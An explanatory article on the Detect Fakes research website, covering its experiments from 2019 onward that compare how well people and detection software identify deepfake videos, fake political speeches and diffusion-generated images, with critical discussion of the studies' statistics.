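# The Detect Fakes website and its deepfake experiments

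## What the Detect Fakes website is and its first experiment, 2019–2020

Detect Fakes is a public website where visitors judge whether a video or image is real or made by AI. It is also an experiment, and researchers publish studies based on the visitors' answers. Matt Groh built it with colleagues while he was a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab, and he now runs it as an assistant professor at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. According to the project's own description, Kellogg School of Management's *Detect Fakes. AI-generated or Real?*, the research began in 2019. Visitors today see still images, some of them photographs and some AI-generated. The first version showed pairs of short videos, with one fake face in each pair.

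A deepfake is a video, image or recording that a neural network has made or altered so that it shows something that did not happen. The word dates from late 2017, according to *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*, Vitak's *Scientific American* podcast about Groh's work. Early deepfakes were mostly face swaps, in which a program lays one person's face over footage of another. The usual method trains a network on pictures of both people. One part of the network, the encoder, learns what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as pose and lighting, and reduces each picture to a short numerical description. Two decoders, one for each person, learn to rebuild faces from these descriptions. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame of the first person and passes the description to the second person's decoder, which draws the second person's face in the first person's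 pose.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

When Groh's team began, most research on detecting deepfakes focused on software. The largest effort was the Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC), which Facebook, Microsoft, the non-profit Partnership on AI and a group of universities announced in September 2019. Contestants could submit programs from December 2019 to the end of March 2020 for a share of $1,000,000 in prizes. The organisers filmed paid actors who had agreed to have their faces manipulated. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) explain in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* that the resulting collection holds 23,654 original videos of 960 people and 104,500 deepfakes based on them, most of which the organisers made with the encoder-and-decoder method. The organisers chose unremarkable content for the clips. Each lasts ten seconds and shows an unknown actor saying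 something uncontroversial in a nondescript place, so viewers must rely on the picture alone and cannot reason that a particular politician would never say such a thing.

About 2,116 teams entered (the organisers counted 2,114), and a program by Selim Seferbekov won. It samples still frames from a clip and finds the faces in them. A second network then classifies the faces, and the program outputs the probability that the clip is a deepfake. During training, Seferbekov blanked out parts of the faces, a common way to stop a network from depending on any one feature.

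Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) call this program the leading model. Their paper, *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It covers the website's first two experiments and compares visitors with the model. They report that the model was 65% accurate on the holdout videos, which were 4,000 clips, half of them fake, that the organisers kept back from contestants.

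The 65% seems to belong to a different set of clips. Meta's announcement, *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), gives 65.18% as the winner's score on a final test of 10,000 clips, whereas the public leaderboard used the 4,000 holdout videos during the contest. The score is an average over two kinds of material, since half of the 10,000 clips featured the DFDC's actors and half came from the internet. The model did far worse on the internet clips. Dolhansky and colleagues report its log loss, a penalty that grows with the probability a program puts on the wrong answer. A program that answers "50%" every time gets 0.69, and the model got 0.20 on the actors' clips and 0.66 on the internet clips. This means it gave the right answer a typical probability of about 82% on the actors' clips and about 52% on the internet ones, barely better than guessing.

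### Why the team built a public site

The contest's rules forbade entries that relied on human judgment, so its results couldn't show how well people detect deepfakes, or whether people and software together do better than either alone. Groh's team wanted to find out, and also to educate the public. On the MIT Media Lab project page, *Detect DeepFakes*, the researchers write that they preferred building public awareness to fine-tuning another model for the contest. They started from the hypothesis that seeing deepfakes and trying to spot them would make people better at discerning video manipulations in future. The page also offers eight tips on where to look for signs of manipulation.

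The team had already tried the format with photographs. In August 2018 they opened a website named Deep Angel, whose software erased objects from photographs and filled in the background. In a feature called "Detect Fakes", visitors saw two photographs and picked the one from which the software had removed something. They then learned the answer and could try again. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) reports 242,216 guesses from 16,542 IP addresses by May 2019.

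Cost was another argument for a public site, because people who visit a website for fun don't have to be paid. Researchers usually use a crowdsourcing platform to pay people for computer tasks, which, as Vitak notes, gets expensive quickly.

### A visit in 2020, and who the visitors were

Visitors first read a notice that Detect Fakes was an MIT research project, that the researchers would collect all guesses anonymously, and that anyone under 18 needed a parent's consent. The site then stored a cookie, a small file in the browser that let the researchers link one person's guesses without a name or a login.

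The website showed visitors two ten-second clips side by side, in random left-right order. One was an original from the DFDC and the other was a deepfake of it, so the room, words and movements matched but the face differed. Visitors chose the clip they thought was the deepfake and immediately learned the correct answer. They could view as many pairs as they liked, with no repeats, and took 42 seconds on average to answer each one.

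Psychologists like this paired-video task because a visitor's general tendency to suspect fakes doesn't affect the result. Someone who judges clips one at a time can catch every deepfake by calling everything fake. That strategy doesn't work with a pair, since the visitor knows that exactly one clip is fake. However, the task is less realistic, because people on social media do not get the original alongside the deepfake.

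These visitors were organic participants, people who found the site themselves and were neither paid nor individually invited. Groh told Vitak that some articles appeared at the launch, that the team tweeted about it, and that the site ranked high in Google searches for deepfake detection. About 1,000 people a month came. A typical link appeared in *Can You Spot a Deepfake?* (Price, 2020), a short notice of 1 May 2020 on a news site for librarians, which also shows that Detect Fakes was open by then. In the first experiment, 34% of participants came from the United States, 6% from Germany, 5% from the United Kingdom, and 3% each from Saudi Arabia and Canada.

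The researchers knew very little about this group beyond their country, and they report no information on age, occupation, education, eyesight or earlier practice with deepfakes. A cookie also identifies a browser rather than a person, so someone who switched from a phone to a laptop would count as two participants, and a family sharing one screen would count as one.

The larger worry is that these people had clicked on a link about deepfakes, so they knew that fakes were present and were looking for them. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), people who were not told to look for deepfakes were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Groh's team later measured 66% among paid participants who judged single videos and knew what they were looking for. The two figures come from separate studies, so alertness may not account for the whole 15-point gap. But a gap this large suggests that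 scores on Detect Fakes show how well people spot deepfakes when they try, which is probably a good deal better than how well they do while scrolling.

### Experiment 1

The site's first published video experiment used 56 pairs of videos from the DFDC's training set, because the organisers had not yet released the holdout videos. The researchers wanted roughly the hardest videos for machines, so they trained their own detection network, ran it on the 100,000 deepfakes in the training set, and kept the 3% on which it was most confidently wrong. They drew 56 at random from these roughly 3,000 deepfakes, excluding any with an obvious, fast flicker in the face.

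They are not necessarily the hardest videos for people. *Deepfake detection* (2020), a separate study, tested human viewers and two detection programs on 120 DFDC videos, and the programs did poorly on deepfakes that the viewers found very easy.

5,524 people took part and judged 26,820 pairs, or just under five each. The team had decided in advance to stop the experiment three months after the thousandth participant and to base its main analysis on people who saw at least ten pairs. Of these 882 people, 82% scored above the leading model's 65%. Groh told Vitak that the average was about 80%.

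Difficulty varied a lot from pair to pair. On half of the pairs, more than 83% of participants chose correctly. On 12 pairs, fewer than 65% did, and on three of those, most participants picked the real video as the fake. People who took longer did slightly worse, by 1.1 percentage points for every extra ten seconds, most likely because hard pairs take longer to judge.

Groh and colleagues built three smaller experiments into the visit to find out what people rely on:

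- **Upside-down videos.** Some visitors, chosen at random, saw an inverted pair in fourth place and others in fifth, and everybody saw one in ninth. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. People are known to be poor at recognising inverted faces, apparently because they take in an upright face as a whole, so the drop suggests that this special skill with faces helps them catch deepfakes. It cannot be the main part of the story, though. Most of the visitors' advantage over guessing survived the flip.
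- **Emotion.** Pop-up messages asked some visitors to think of a time when they had been really angry, happy or anxious. The messages had no detectable effect on accuracy. They had none on the feelings that people reported either, so this was a failed attempt to create emotion and not a test of what emotion does.
- **Delay.** For some visitors the site loaded 600 milliseconds late, to give them time for reflection. This made no detectable difference. Six tenths of a second is not much time to reflect in, and the result leaves open whether a real pause would help.

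### Did people beat the machine?

The experiment's 82% figure does not support the conclusion that four in five visitors are better than the best detection software of 2020.

The model was never tested on the pairs that visitors saw. Its 65% comes from other clips, half of them from the internet, where it did little better than chance. Visitors saw no internet clips. The organisers had also distorted about 79% of the contest's test clips to make detection harder, for example by adding blur, changing the frame rate or drifting text across the picture. The training clips, from which the visitors' pairs came, had no such distortions. Software did much better on clips closer to the ones visitors saw. The best entry on the 4,000 holdout videos reached 82.56%, and Seferbekov's program ranked fourth there. Running the model on the 56 pairs would not have been a fair test either, because it had trained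 on the collection they came from. But the team had picked these pairs because a network failed on them, and the leading model might have failed on some of them too.

The model also judged one clip at a time, and pairs are easier. Signal detection theory, the standard account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, gives a rough idea of how much easier. It treats each clip as producing an amount of evidence of fakery that varies randomly around one average for real clips and a higher average for fakes. The distance between the averages, in units of the random variation, is called d′ ("d prime"). Landy shows in *Signal Detection Theory* that a judge who sees two clips and picks the one with more evidence of fakery performs as if d′ were √2, or about 1.41, times as large.

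As an illustration, take a judge who is right about 65% of single clips and has no leaning towards "real" or "fake":

1. On single clips such a judge's accuracy is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. An accuracy of 65% puts that point at 0.385, so d′ is 0.77.
2. On pairs, d′ grows to 0.77 × 1.41, or about 1.09.
3. Half of that is 0.545, and Φ(0.545) is 0.71.

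A score of 65% on single clips therefore corresponds to about 71% on pairs, below the visitors' average of 80%. The software's score of 82.56% on the holdout videos corresponds to about 91% on pairs, well above that average. Whether the visitors outperformed the software depends on which of its two scores is the fairer measure.

None of this measures the model. The calculation assumes that evidence varies equally for real and fake clips, and that the two clips in a pair give independent evidence. The second assumption looks wrong here because both clips show the same performance, so a visitor can compare them moment by moment. This may make pairs even easier to judge. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, notes that the √2 rule sometimes fails when the task is to tell two things apart.

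Individual scores based on so few answers are also imprecise. Someone who saw exactly ten pairs needed seven right to pass 65%, and about one person in six would get at least that many by guessing. Seven out of ten is below 71%, so raising the threshold from 65% to 71% would move everyone with that score from above the model to below it.

Finally, the main analysis covers only 882 people, 16% of those who took part. The rest left before their tenth pair. Those who stayed may have been more motivated, or may have stayed because they were doing well, but the visitors were anonymous, so there is no way to find out. The team's next experiment addressed several of these problems by showing single videos from the holdout set, running the leading model on the same videos, and paying some participants.

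## Judging single videos with and without AI advice, 2020–2021

In the second experiment of Groh and colleagues' PNAS paper, which ran from November 2020 to January 2021, visitors to Detect Fakes judged one video at a time. After giving each answer, they saw the leading model's estimate and could revise it. The team drew 50 clips at random from the 4,000 DFDC holdout videos, 25 real and 25 deepfakes, and added four clips of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un, one real and one fake for each leader.

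The 304 recruited participants came from Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. They earned $7.28 an hour, with a 20% bonus for the top tenth, and almost all judged 20 videos. The 9,188 organic participants could stop whenever they liked. They typically judged about seven videos, and one in ten judged more than 17.

### The slider and the score

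All participants first read that half of the videos were deepfakes. They then watched an attention check, a clip in which a man's face visibly morphs while he warns viewers that it isn't real. The main regression excludes people who failed this check and covers 229 of the recruited participants and 7,563 of the organic ones.

For each video after that:

1. The participant watched a ten-second clip.
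2. They moved a slider to anywhere between "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" and "100% confidence this is a DeepFake". The middle meant that both were equally likely.
3. The site displayed the leading model's estimate of the probability that the clip was a deepfake.
4. The participant could move the slider again.

Recruited participants took a median of 22 seconds over the first answer and three seconds over the revision.

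Groh and colleagues turned each answer into a score between 0 and 1. Someone who is 82% confident that a clip is a deepfake scores 0.82 if it is one and 0.18 if it isn't.

This linear score favours extreme answers. If someone believes there is a 60% chance that a clip is fake, answering 60% scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while answering 100% scores 0.60. Participants can therefore maximise their expected score by moving the slider all the way to one end. Penalising the square of the error would remove this incentive. The percentages of correct answers below avoid the problem because any answer that scores above 0.5 counts as correct, however far the slider is from the middle. An answer of exactly 50% counts as incorrect.

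### Individuals, crowds and the model

| | Correct answers | Correct crowd means | People who scored above the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruited participants | 66% | 76% | 13% |
| All organic participants | 69% | 80% | – |
| Organic, at least 10 videos | 72% | 86% | 27% |
| Organic, fewer than 10 videos | – | – | 37% |
| Leading model | 80% | – | – |

The recruited participants did about as well as the website's organic volunteers. This eases the worry that people who seek out a deepfake quiz are far better at it than everyone else.

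Both groups did worse than the model, and for the recruited participants almost all of the gap came from the deepfakes. They recognised 75% of the real clips, compared with the model's 76%, but only 57% of the deepfakes, compared with its 84%. The model's 80% accuracy may understate its performance. It failed on ten of the 50 clips, but its estimate was exactly 50% on seven of those and pointed to the wrong answer on only three.

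The 80% accuracy is another sign that the 65% in the PNAS paper was measured on different clips. A program that was right about 65% of the holdout videos would get 40 or more of a random 50 right less than 2% of the time.

The crowd mean, which is the average of everybody's answers about one clip, closed the gap between people and the model. Averaging helps because mistakes that differ from person to person tend to cancel out. Between 945 and 1,168 organic participants judged each clip. But there were only 50 clips, so a crowd that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 86% of the time differ by three clips. It is therefore safer to call the crowds and the model about equally accurate than to say which was better.

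The results were similar on a second measure, AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen deepfake gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real clip. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The model's AUC was 0.957 and the recruited crowd's was 0.936. *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, also found that pooling answers helped. Listeners' AUC was 0.74 individually and 0.96 when the researchers averaged their answers for each clip.

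The crowd and the model made different mistakes. The crowd was right on eight clips that the model got wrong, and the model was right on five to twelve that the crowd got wrong, depending on the crowd. Both were wrong on only two clips. One was extremely blurry, and the other was filmed from below and showed a woman whose glasses caught the light.

Luck explains most of why the visitors with the least practice appear likeliest to beat the model in the last column of the table. For example, someone who is right about 69% of videos in the long run and sees seven of them would need six or seven right to score above 80%. The chance of exactly six is 7 × 0.69⁶ × 0.31, or 23.4%, and the chance of all seven is 0.69⁷, or 7.4%. About 31% of such people would therefore appear to beat the model without being better than it.

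Luck affects a score less when a person judges more clips. Recruited participants judged 18 or 19 of the 50 clips on average. Someone with a 66% chance of judging each clip correctly would score above 80% on that many clips only about 7% to 9% of the time. In fact, 13% of recruited participants did, which suggests that people differ somewhat in skill.

### What the model's advice did

After seeing the model's estimate, participants changed their answer in 24% of trials, and in half of those they switched between judging the video real and judging it fake. The recruited participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

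Groh and colleagues write in their abstract that participants who see the model's prediction are more accurate than either participants or the model alone. This holds for the participants' pooled answers, which outperformed both the model and the unaided crowd at every false-alarm rate. It does not hold for individuals, who were right 73% of the time with the prediction, compared with 80% for the model. Someone who always copied the model would have done better.

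Participants also had trouble telling good advice from bad. Their accuracy scores rose by 10.4% on average on the 40 clips where the model was right. They fell by 2.7% on the ten where it was wrong or undecided, and by 18% on the very blurry clip. No comparison group revised its answers without advice, so some of the overall gain may have come from taking a second look, though that can't easily explain why the change in accuracy depended on whether the advice was good.

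The model's advice was worst on the videos of the political leaders. It put the probability of a deepfake at 2% for the Kim video and 8% for the Putin video, but both were deepfakes. After participants saw these estimates, the share who judged the video correctly fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin.

The model most likely failed on the leaders' clips because it was trained mainly on face swaps, and these were lip-syncs, in which a program keeps the person's own face and redraws the mouth to fit new words. The model also analyzes still frames separately, so it would have trouble detecting a mouth that moves oddly over time. Human viewers could also consider whether Kim Jong-un gives speeches in English, which the model could not. On the four leaders' clips, 60% of recruited participants did better than the model, as did 68% of the organic participants who saw at least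 ten videos.

That is decent evidence that the model didn't carry over to new kinds of fakes, but much weaker evidence that people are good at spotting political ones. There were only two political fakes, and 56% on one of them is not far from guessing. Groh's team later ran a larger study of political speeches.

### Altered faces, anger and skin colour

The site showed half of the clips as they were. It turned a sixth of them upside down, split the face in another sixth so that the top and bottom halves didn't line up, and put a black bar over the eyes in the rest. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points.

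| | Recruited | Organic | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | −4.3 | −5.3 | −12.1 |
| Halves out of line | −6.1 | −7.0 | +1.1 (could be chance) |
| Eyes covered | −4.4 | −4.0 | −0.3 (could be chance) |

Recruited participants averaged 65.5 on unaltered clips, 15.5 points above the 50 expected from guessing. Splitting the face removed about 40% of that advantage.

Groh and colleagues take the results as further support for the idea that seeing faces as wholes helps people catch deepfakes, but the three alterations do not support it equally well. Turning the clip upside down hurt the model's performance more than people's, even though the model has no human face perception to disrupt. Perhaps anything that has learned from upright faces does worse with inverted ones. The bar over the eyes may simply have covered up some artifacts. The split face is the best test because it breaks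 up the whole face while leaving nearly everything visible. It also hurt people's performance the most and did not hurt the model's.

The model's designer had blanked out parts of faces during training, so it is less impressive that the black bar didn't affect its performance. Groh and colleagues suspect that its robustness to the split face and the bar may be a flaw and a sign that it fits its training clips too closely.

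The team also retested whether anger impairs judgment, after the pop-up messages in the first experiment had failed to change anyone's mood. Some recruited participants first wrote about the things that made them angriest, while others described their day. The angry group did no worse overall, but it scored 5.2 points lower on real clips (p = 0.032), more often mistaking them for fakes. The pattern held on 22 of the 25 real clips, and the team had predicted before the experiment that anger would do harm. They still draw no firm conclusion, because the result only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, there was no matching effect on deepfakes, and the first experiment had found no effect.

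The researchers labelled the 50 clips by hand for seven features. People's accuracy was 8.8 percentage points lower on the 12 clips that included a person with dark skin. The model's accuracy was 11.8 points lower on those clips, but it gave only one answer per clip, so that difference could be due to chance. The researchers didn't assign skin colour at random, so lighting or other differences between the clips may partly explain the gaps.

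Accuracy may also depend on the viewer's race. In *Diverse Misinformation*, white viewers did slightly worse than guessing on people they took to be non-white, while viewers of colour did slightly better than guessing.

### Participants knew that half the videos were fake

As in the first experiment, participants were looking for deepfakes. This time they also knew that half the videos were fake, whereas people scrolling through a news feed aren't told how many fakes to expect.

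The best available comparison is still the 51% in *Diverse Misinformation*. Its 2,016 participants thought they were rating people's communication styles. Each watched two DFDC clips and answered questions about the speaker's tone and likability. The researchers then explained what deepfakes are and asked whether the people in the clips had been real. Participants took about 72% of the deepfakes for real videos. Groh's recruited participants, who knew to look for deepfakes, missed 43% of them.

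The 51% may be too pessimistic. These participants had to answer from memory and were asked whether the person was real or "fictionally created for this video", an odd description of an actor with a swapped face. The clips were also different. A proper test would randomly assign people to a warning or no warning and show both groups the same videos.

The 50% base rate also matters because a larger share of accusations would be false if deepfakes were rarer. On unaltered clips, leaving out undecided answers, recruited participants flagged 60% of the deepfakes and 25% of the real videos. If they flagged videos at the same rates in a set of 1,000 with ten fakes, they would flag six fakes and about 248 real videos, so roughly 98% of their accusations would be false. In practice they would presumably become less suspicious, but they would then catch fewer fakes too.

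Groh and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the experiment's base rate, the share of videos that are deepfakes, does not reflect the real one. They recommend tests in which people do not know the base rate, ideally inside a social media feed where they can see who shared a video. They add that the DFDC's bland clips may not resemble the most harmful deepfakes, that they tested no professional fact-checkers, and that their comparison applies only to the best software of 2020.

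### People and detectors in 2026

People's results on the DFDC's videos have hardly changed. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 70 of the videos to 1,901 students at the University of Florida, who were right 63% of the time. The students recognised 75% of the real clips and 50% of the deepfakes. Two detection programs from 2018 and 2019 scored 39% and 49%. The researchers deliberately chose programs that hadn't trained on the DFDC, so the test measured how well old detectors handle unfamiliar videos, and they acknowledge that it may not show the best that software can do.

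Results on newer fakes are more mixed. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) had 271 paid participants rate silent five-second clips on a five-point scale from "Definitely computer generated" to "Definitely taken by camera". The average ratings reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the best of ten detectors. However, each average combined the ratings of about 17 people, while the detectors were single programs published between 2018 and 2023. The crowd also missed more than half of the fakes from the most advanced generators. It rated most of these fakes as more suspicious than the real clips, but not suspicious enough to cross the midpoint of the scale.

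Pooling judgments can even make detection worse. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, collected ten judgments on each of 96 videos, three quarters of which had altered sound, pictures or both. In the harder of the two sets, individuals missed 55% of the fakes and the majority vote missed 72%. Averaging removes mistakes that people make independently, but if most viewers fall for the same fake, the majority vote is wrong too. The majority vote was correct for 44% of the videos in the harder set and 65% in the other. If half the videos had been real, the same error rates would have given accuracies of about 60% and 74%.

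Viewers may not notice when their judgments are less accurate. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), people correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

The most recent test uses clips in which AI generated the whole scene, not just the face. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real videos of people speaking and 2,420 imitations from seven recent generators, including Google's Veo 3.1 and Kling 3.0. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips without knowing how many were fake. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the generated ones. They caught 74.5% of the fakes from an older style of collection, which were mostly face swaps and animated portraits.

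The volunteers caught 52.6% of the generated clips and called only 24% of the real clips fake. A generated clip that looked perfectly real would also be called fake about 24% of the time, so the researchers are too harsh in calling 52.6% barely above chance. Across real and generated clips, the volunteers were right about 64% of the time, close to the 66% of Groh's recruited participants. They caught only 25% of the clips that Lightricks' LTX 2.3 generated from a still frame of the real video, about the rate at which they called real clips fake.

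The study tested nine detectors published in 2025 or 2026, all trained on face manipulations collected in 2019. One fell from an AUC of 0.94 on the older style of fakes to 0.50 on the new clips, where the best detector reached 0.70. The training data caused much of the problem. When the researchers retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators that weren't in its training data, but stayed at 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Retraining it on a different generator's clips made it slightly worse overall. As in Groh's experiment, people and software failed on different videos. Several detectors had AUCs of around 0.80 on the LTX clips that viewers couldn't tell from real ones.

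## Political speeches and AI-generated images, 2021–2026

The DFDC's clips showed unknown actors saying unremarkable things, so viewers could judge them only by the picture. When a president's speech is faked, viewers also know the voice and have some idea of what the speaker believes, and they may come across the same words as a quotation, a sound clip or a video. In March 2021, Groh's team put political speeches on Detect Fakes to find out which of these things help people spot fakes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 recruited participants, plus a much larger set of answers from website visitors.

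### The Presidential Deepfakes Dataset

The Presidential Deepfakes Dataset consists of 32 clips of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, averaging 21 seconds each. Half are genuine. To make the other half, the researchers wrote a speech, a professional voice actor recorded it, and a program lip-synced real footage of the president to the recording.

The team also balanced what the presidents say. Both the real and the fake speeches include some statements that fit the public's idea of the speaker's politics and some that clash with it, so judging a speech only by whether the president would say it helps very little.

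The site showed each statement in one of seven formats, chosen at random: a transcript, audio alone, silent video, or a combination of these. Participants knew that half of the statements were fake. They rated their confidence on a slider and then learned the answer. The team ran this version with 501 people from Prolific in spring 2021, and with 41,313 organic participants between March 2021 and June 2022. In 2023 it showed a revised set with synthetic voices to another 1,006 people from Prolific. The table gives the share of correct answers.

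| | Recruited, 2021 (actors' voices) | Website visitors, 2021–22 (actors' voices) | Recruited, 2023 (synthetic voices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64% | 65% | – |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Sound only | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |
| Video with sound and subtitles | 85% | 82% | – |

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. This conflicts with the common worry that a false story is most convincing as a video. But participants scored low on transcripts partly because the team had deliberately made the content uninformative. A real forger might well make a politician say things that sound wrong to anyone who follows the news.

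The visitors scored 43% on transcripts, which is worse than guessing, so they called the real statements fake more often than the invented ones. About three quarters of the visitors were outside the United States and may have been less familiar with how the two men talk, but that would better explain a score near 50% than one below it.

The researchers also excluded 31,369 visitors who failed the attention check, an obviously fake clip. These were 43% of the visitors who took the check, compared with about 8% of the recruited group. Some of the excluded visitors probably clicked through without watching.

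### Synthetic voices and the number of fakes

Aruna Sankaranarayanan, who led the study with Groh, told The Tech (2024), MIT's student newspaper, that seeing and hearing a speech helps people spot fakes more than the team had thought. How much it helps depends on the voice.

In June 2023 the team remade the 16 fakes with better source footage, visual touch-ups and background noise. It made two versions of each, one with a voice actor and one with a text-to-speech program trained on the president's voice. The 302 recruited participants, who each watched a sample of the videos, recognised 83% of the fakes with actors' voices but only 72% of those with synthetic voices. They did worst on a synthetic-voice video of Trump talking about his respect for women.

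The last column of the table shows that scores on transcripts hardly changed between 2021 and 2023, while scores on sound alone fell by 16 points. The change to synthetic voices isn't the only possible cause, since the 2023 participants also got no feedback and didn't know how many fakes to expect. Still, with synthetic voices, sound alone was barely more useful than silent video with subtitles. In 2021, listeners were probably relying largely on an impersonator's failure to sound like the president.

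Seeing the footage can also make a voice more believable. The team showed 206 people genuine speeches, some with the president's own voice and some with an actor's, and asked whose voice it was. Participants were right about 80% of the time with or without the footage, but they suspected an actor in 55% of the sound clips and 45% of the videos.

The 2023 experiment with synthetic voices also tested whether the proportion of fakes affects people's judgments, which the face-swap experiments had left open. Some participants saw four fakes among 20 speeches and others saw 16. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the two groups. The people who saw 16 fakes were 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes, so they were less ready to call a speech fake. Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect that many fakes.

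This partly answers the objection that half of the items on Detect Fakes are fake, while very few items in a news feed are. People seem to tell real from fake about as well when the share of fakes changes. But even the lower base rate, 20%, is much higher than in a news feed.

### Viewers who were not asked about fakes

The last of the five experiments, in December 2023, was the closest to ordinary viewing. The team moved it off the Detect Fakes website, whose name would have revealed the experiment's purpose, and asked 200 recruited participants only what came to mind after each speech. Three of the researchers then read the answers and marked those that expressed suspicion.

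| | Suspicion of fakes | Suspicion of real speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 7.3% | 4.8% |
| Sound only | 13.0% | 8.6% |
| Video with sound | 32.4% | 6% |

Unprompted viewers thus voiced doubts about only a third of the fake videos, and rarely about real ones. This is still more encouraging than the near-chance result in *Diverse Misinformation*. Some viewers may have had doubts but written about something else. However, they had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write at least 50 characters, which is more thought than people give most posts.

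Half of the participants saw the obviously fake attention-check clip before the speeches, and the others saw it afterwards. Seeing it first raised suspicion of fakes by 7.4 points (p = 0.057) and of real speeches by 6.3 points (p = 0.001). This looks like a general rise in distrust, since suspicion of real speeches went up almost as much as suspicion of fakes. Groh and colleagues, however, count the result in favour of educating people about manipulation.

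### How good the fakes were

The fakes were not as good as the best deepfakes of the time. Groh and colleagues acknowledge that they used lip-syncing, which works well when a person faces the camera and is already talking. They also acknowledge that the greatest political danger may come from a single highly polished video, and give the Tom Cruise deepfakes on TikTok as an example. A campaign or a government could afford the work such a video takes. Chris Umé, who made the Cruise clips, corrected individual frames by hand and, according to Vitak, spent about 24 hours on every 30 seconds.

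The researchers reply that the fakes can't have been too obvious, because people missed 28% of the ones with synthetic voices. That is a fair defence of the 2023 set but a weaker one of the 2021 clips, because recruited participants caught 87% of those when they watched them with sound.

### The image test of 2024

After Groh moved to Northwestern, the website switched to still images from diffusion models, programs that make a picture matching a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, analyse the answers from February to August 2024, all from organic participants. Visitors saw one image at a time, said whether it was real or AI-generated, and learned the answer.

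In total, 50,444 people gave 749,828 answers on 1,083 images. Most of the findings come from the main phase, which ended on 22 June and had 37,568 participants, 539,749 answers and 599 images. Of those images, 149 were real photographs and 450 were made with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly or Stable Diffusion. A second phase added 3,787 participants and 83,577 answers on 482 new images. The two phases together fall about 9,000 people and 126,000 answers short of the totals, and the paper does not explain the gap. Its abstract also wrongly reports the totals as if they covered only the 599 images. The team has released the responses, images and code.

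In the main phase, visitors recognised 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones, but accuracy varied widely between images. The most deceptive AI image fooled 68% of viewers, and 72% took one real photograph for a fake. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), the business school's own account of the study, mistakenly attributes the lowest score, 32%, to a person rather than an image. It also puts overall accuracy at about five images in six, while the paper's figures give about three in four.

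Of the 15,205 people who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right. Only 1% would do so by guessing. But most of these high scorers may not be unusually skilled, since about 24% of people would get nine or more right if everyone had a three-in-four chance of judging each image correctly.

**Viewing time.** From the sixth image on, the site randomly limited how long each picture stayed visible.

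| | 1 second | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI images | 72% | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| Real images | 72% | 77% | no clear further gain | no clear further gain |

The share of AI images on which viewers did no better than chance fell from 43% when they had one second to look to 17% when they had 20 seconds. Viewers did no better with unlimited time than with 20 seconds.

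Only a randomised test could have shown that looking longer helps, since when people choose their own pace, slow answers tend to be wrong because the items are hard. This was the pattern in the first Detect Fakes experiment and in the 2026 video test by Shykula and colleagues, whose volunteers took a median of 6.5 seconds over correct answers and 8.7 over wrong ones. Even visitors who got only one second to look were right nearly three times in four, though they had come to the site to look for fakes.

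People had the most trouble identifying AI portraits, with 72.7% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for full-body pictures of one person and 76.2% for posed groups. A portrait usually has a blurred background and a simple pose, which leaves the generator fewer chances to make a mistake. Real portraits were also the hardest real images to identify, perhaps because photographers often retouch them.

The figures only partly support Kamali and colleagues' summary that accuracy rises with the complexity of the scene. Candid group pictures were the most complex, but accuracy on them was 73.4%, almost as low as on portraits.

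### How the choice of images moved the results

The 76% figure comes from a selected set of images, so it is not the share of all AI images that people can recognise. The team generated more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look fake at first glance. It then excluded from the analysis every image that more than 90% of viewers identified correctly, which removed 68 AI images and four real ones. This was reasonable because the researchers wanted to study ambiguous cases, but both steps make people look worse at the task.

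If viewers were right 95% of the time on the 68 images omitted in the second step, including those images would raise accuracy from 76% to (382 × 76 + 68 × 95) / 450, or about 79%. Accuracy on the real photographs would barely change.

Hand-picking probably mattered more, and the second phase measured its effect. The researchers took 39 of their chosen AI images, generated at least 11 new ones from each image's prompt, and put all 482 on the site. The hand-picked images fooled more visitors than 84% of the new ones did.

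The benefit of picking was greatest for the most deceptive images. Viewers did 31 points better on the new versions of images they had recognised 30% to 50% of the time, and four points better on new versions of those they had recognised more than 80% of the time. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because the researchers grouped the originals by how well they had fooled people, and a new attempt at an unusually deceptive image will usually fool fewer people. They also drew the 39 images evenly from different levels of difficulty, so the average benefit in this sample may not hold for all 450.

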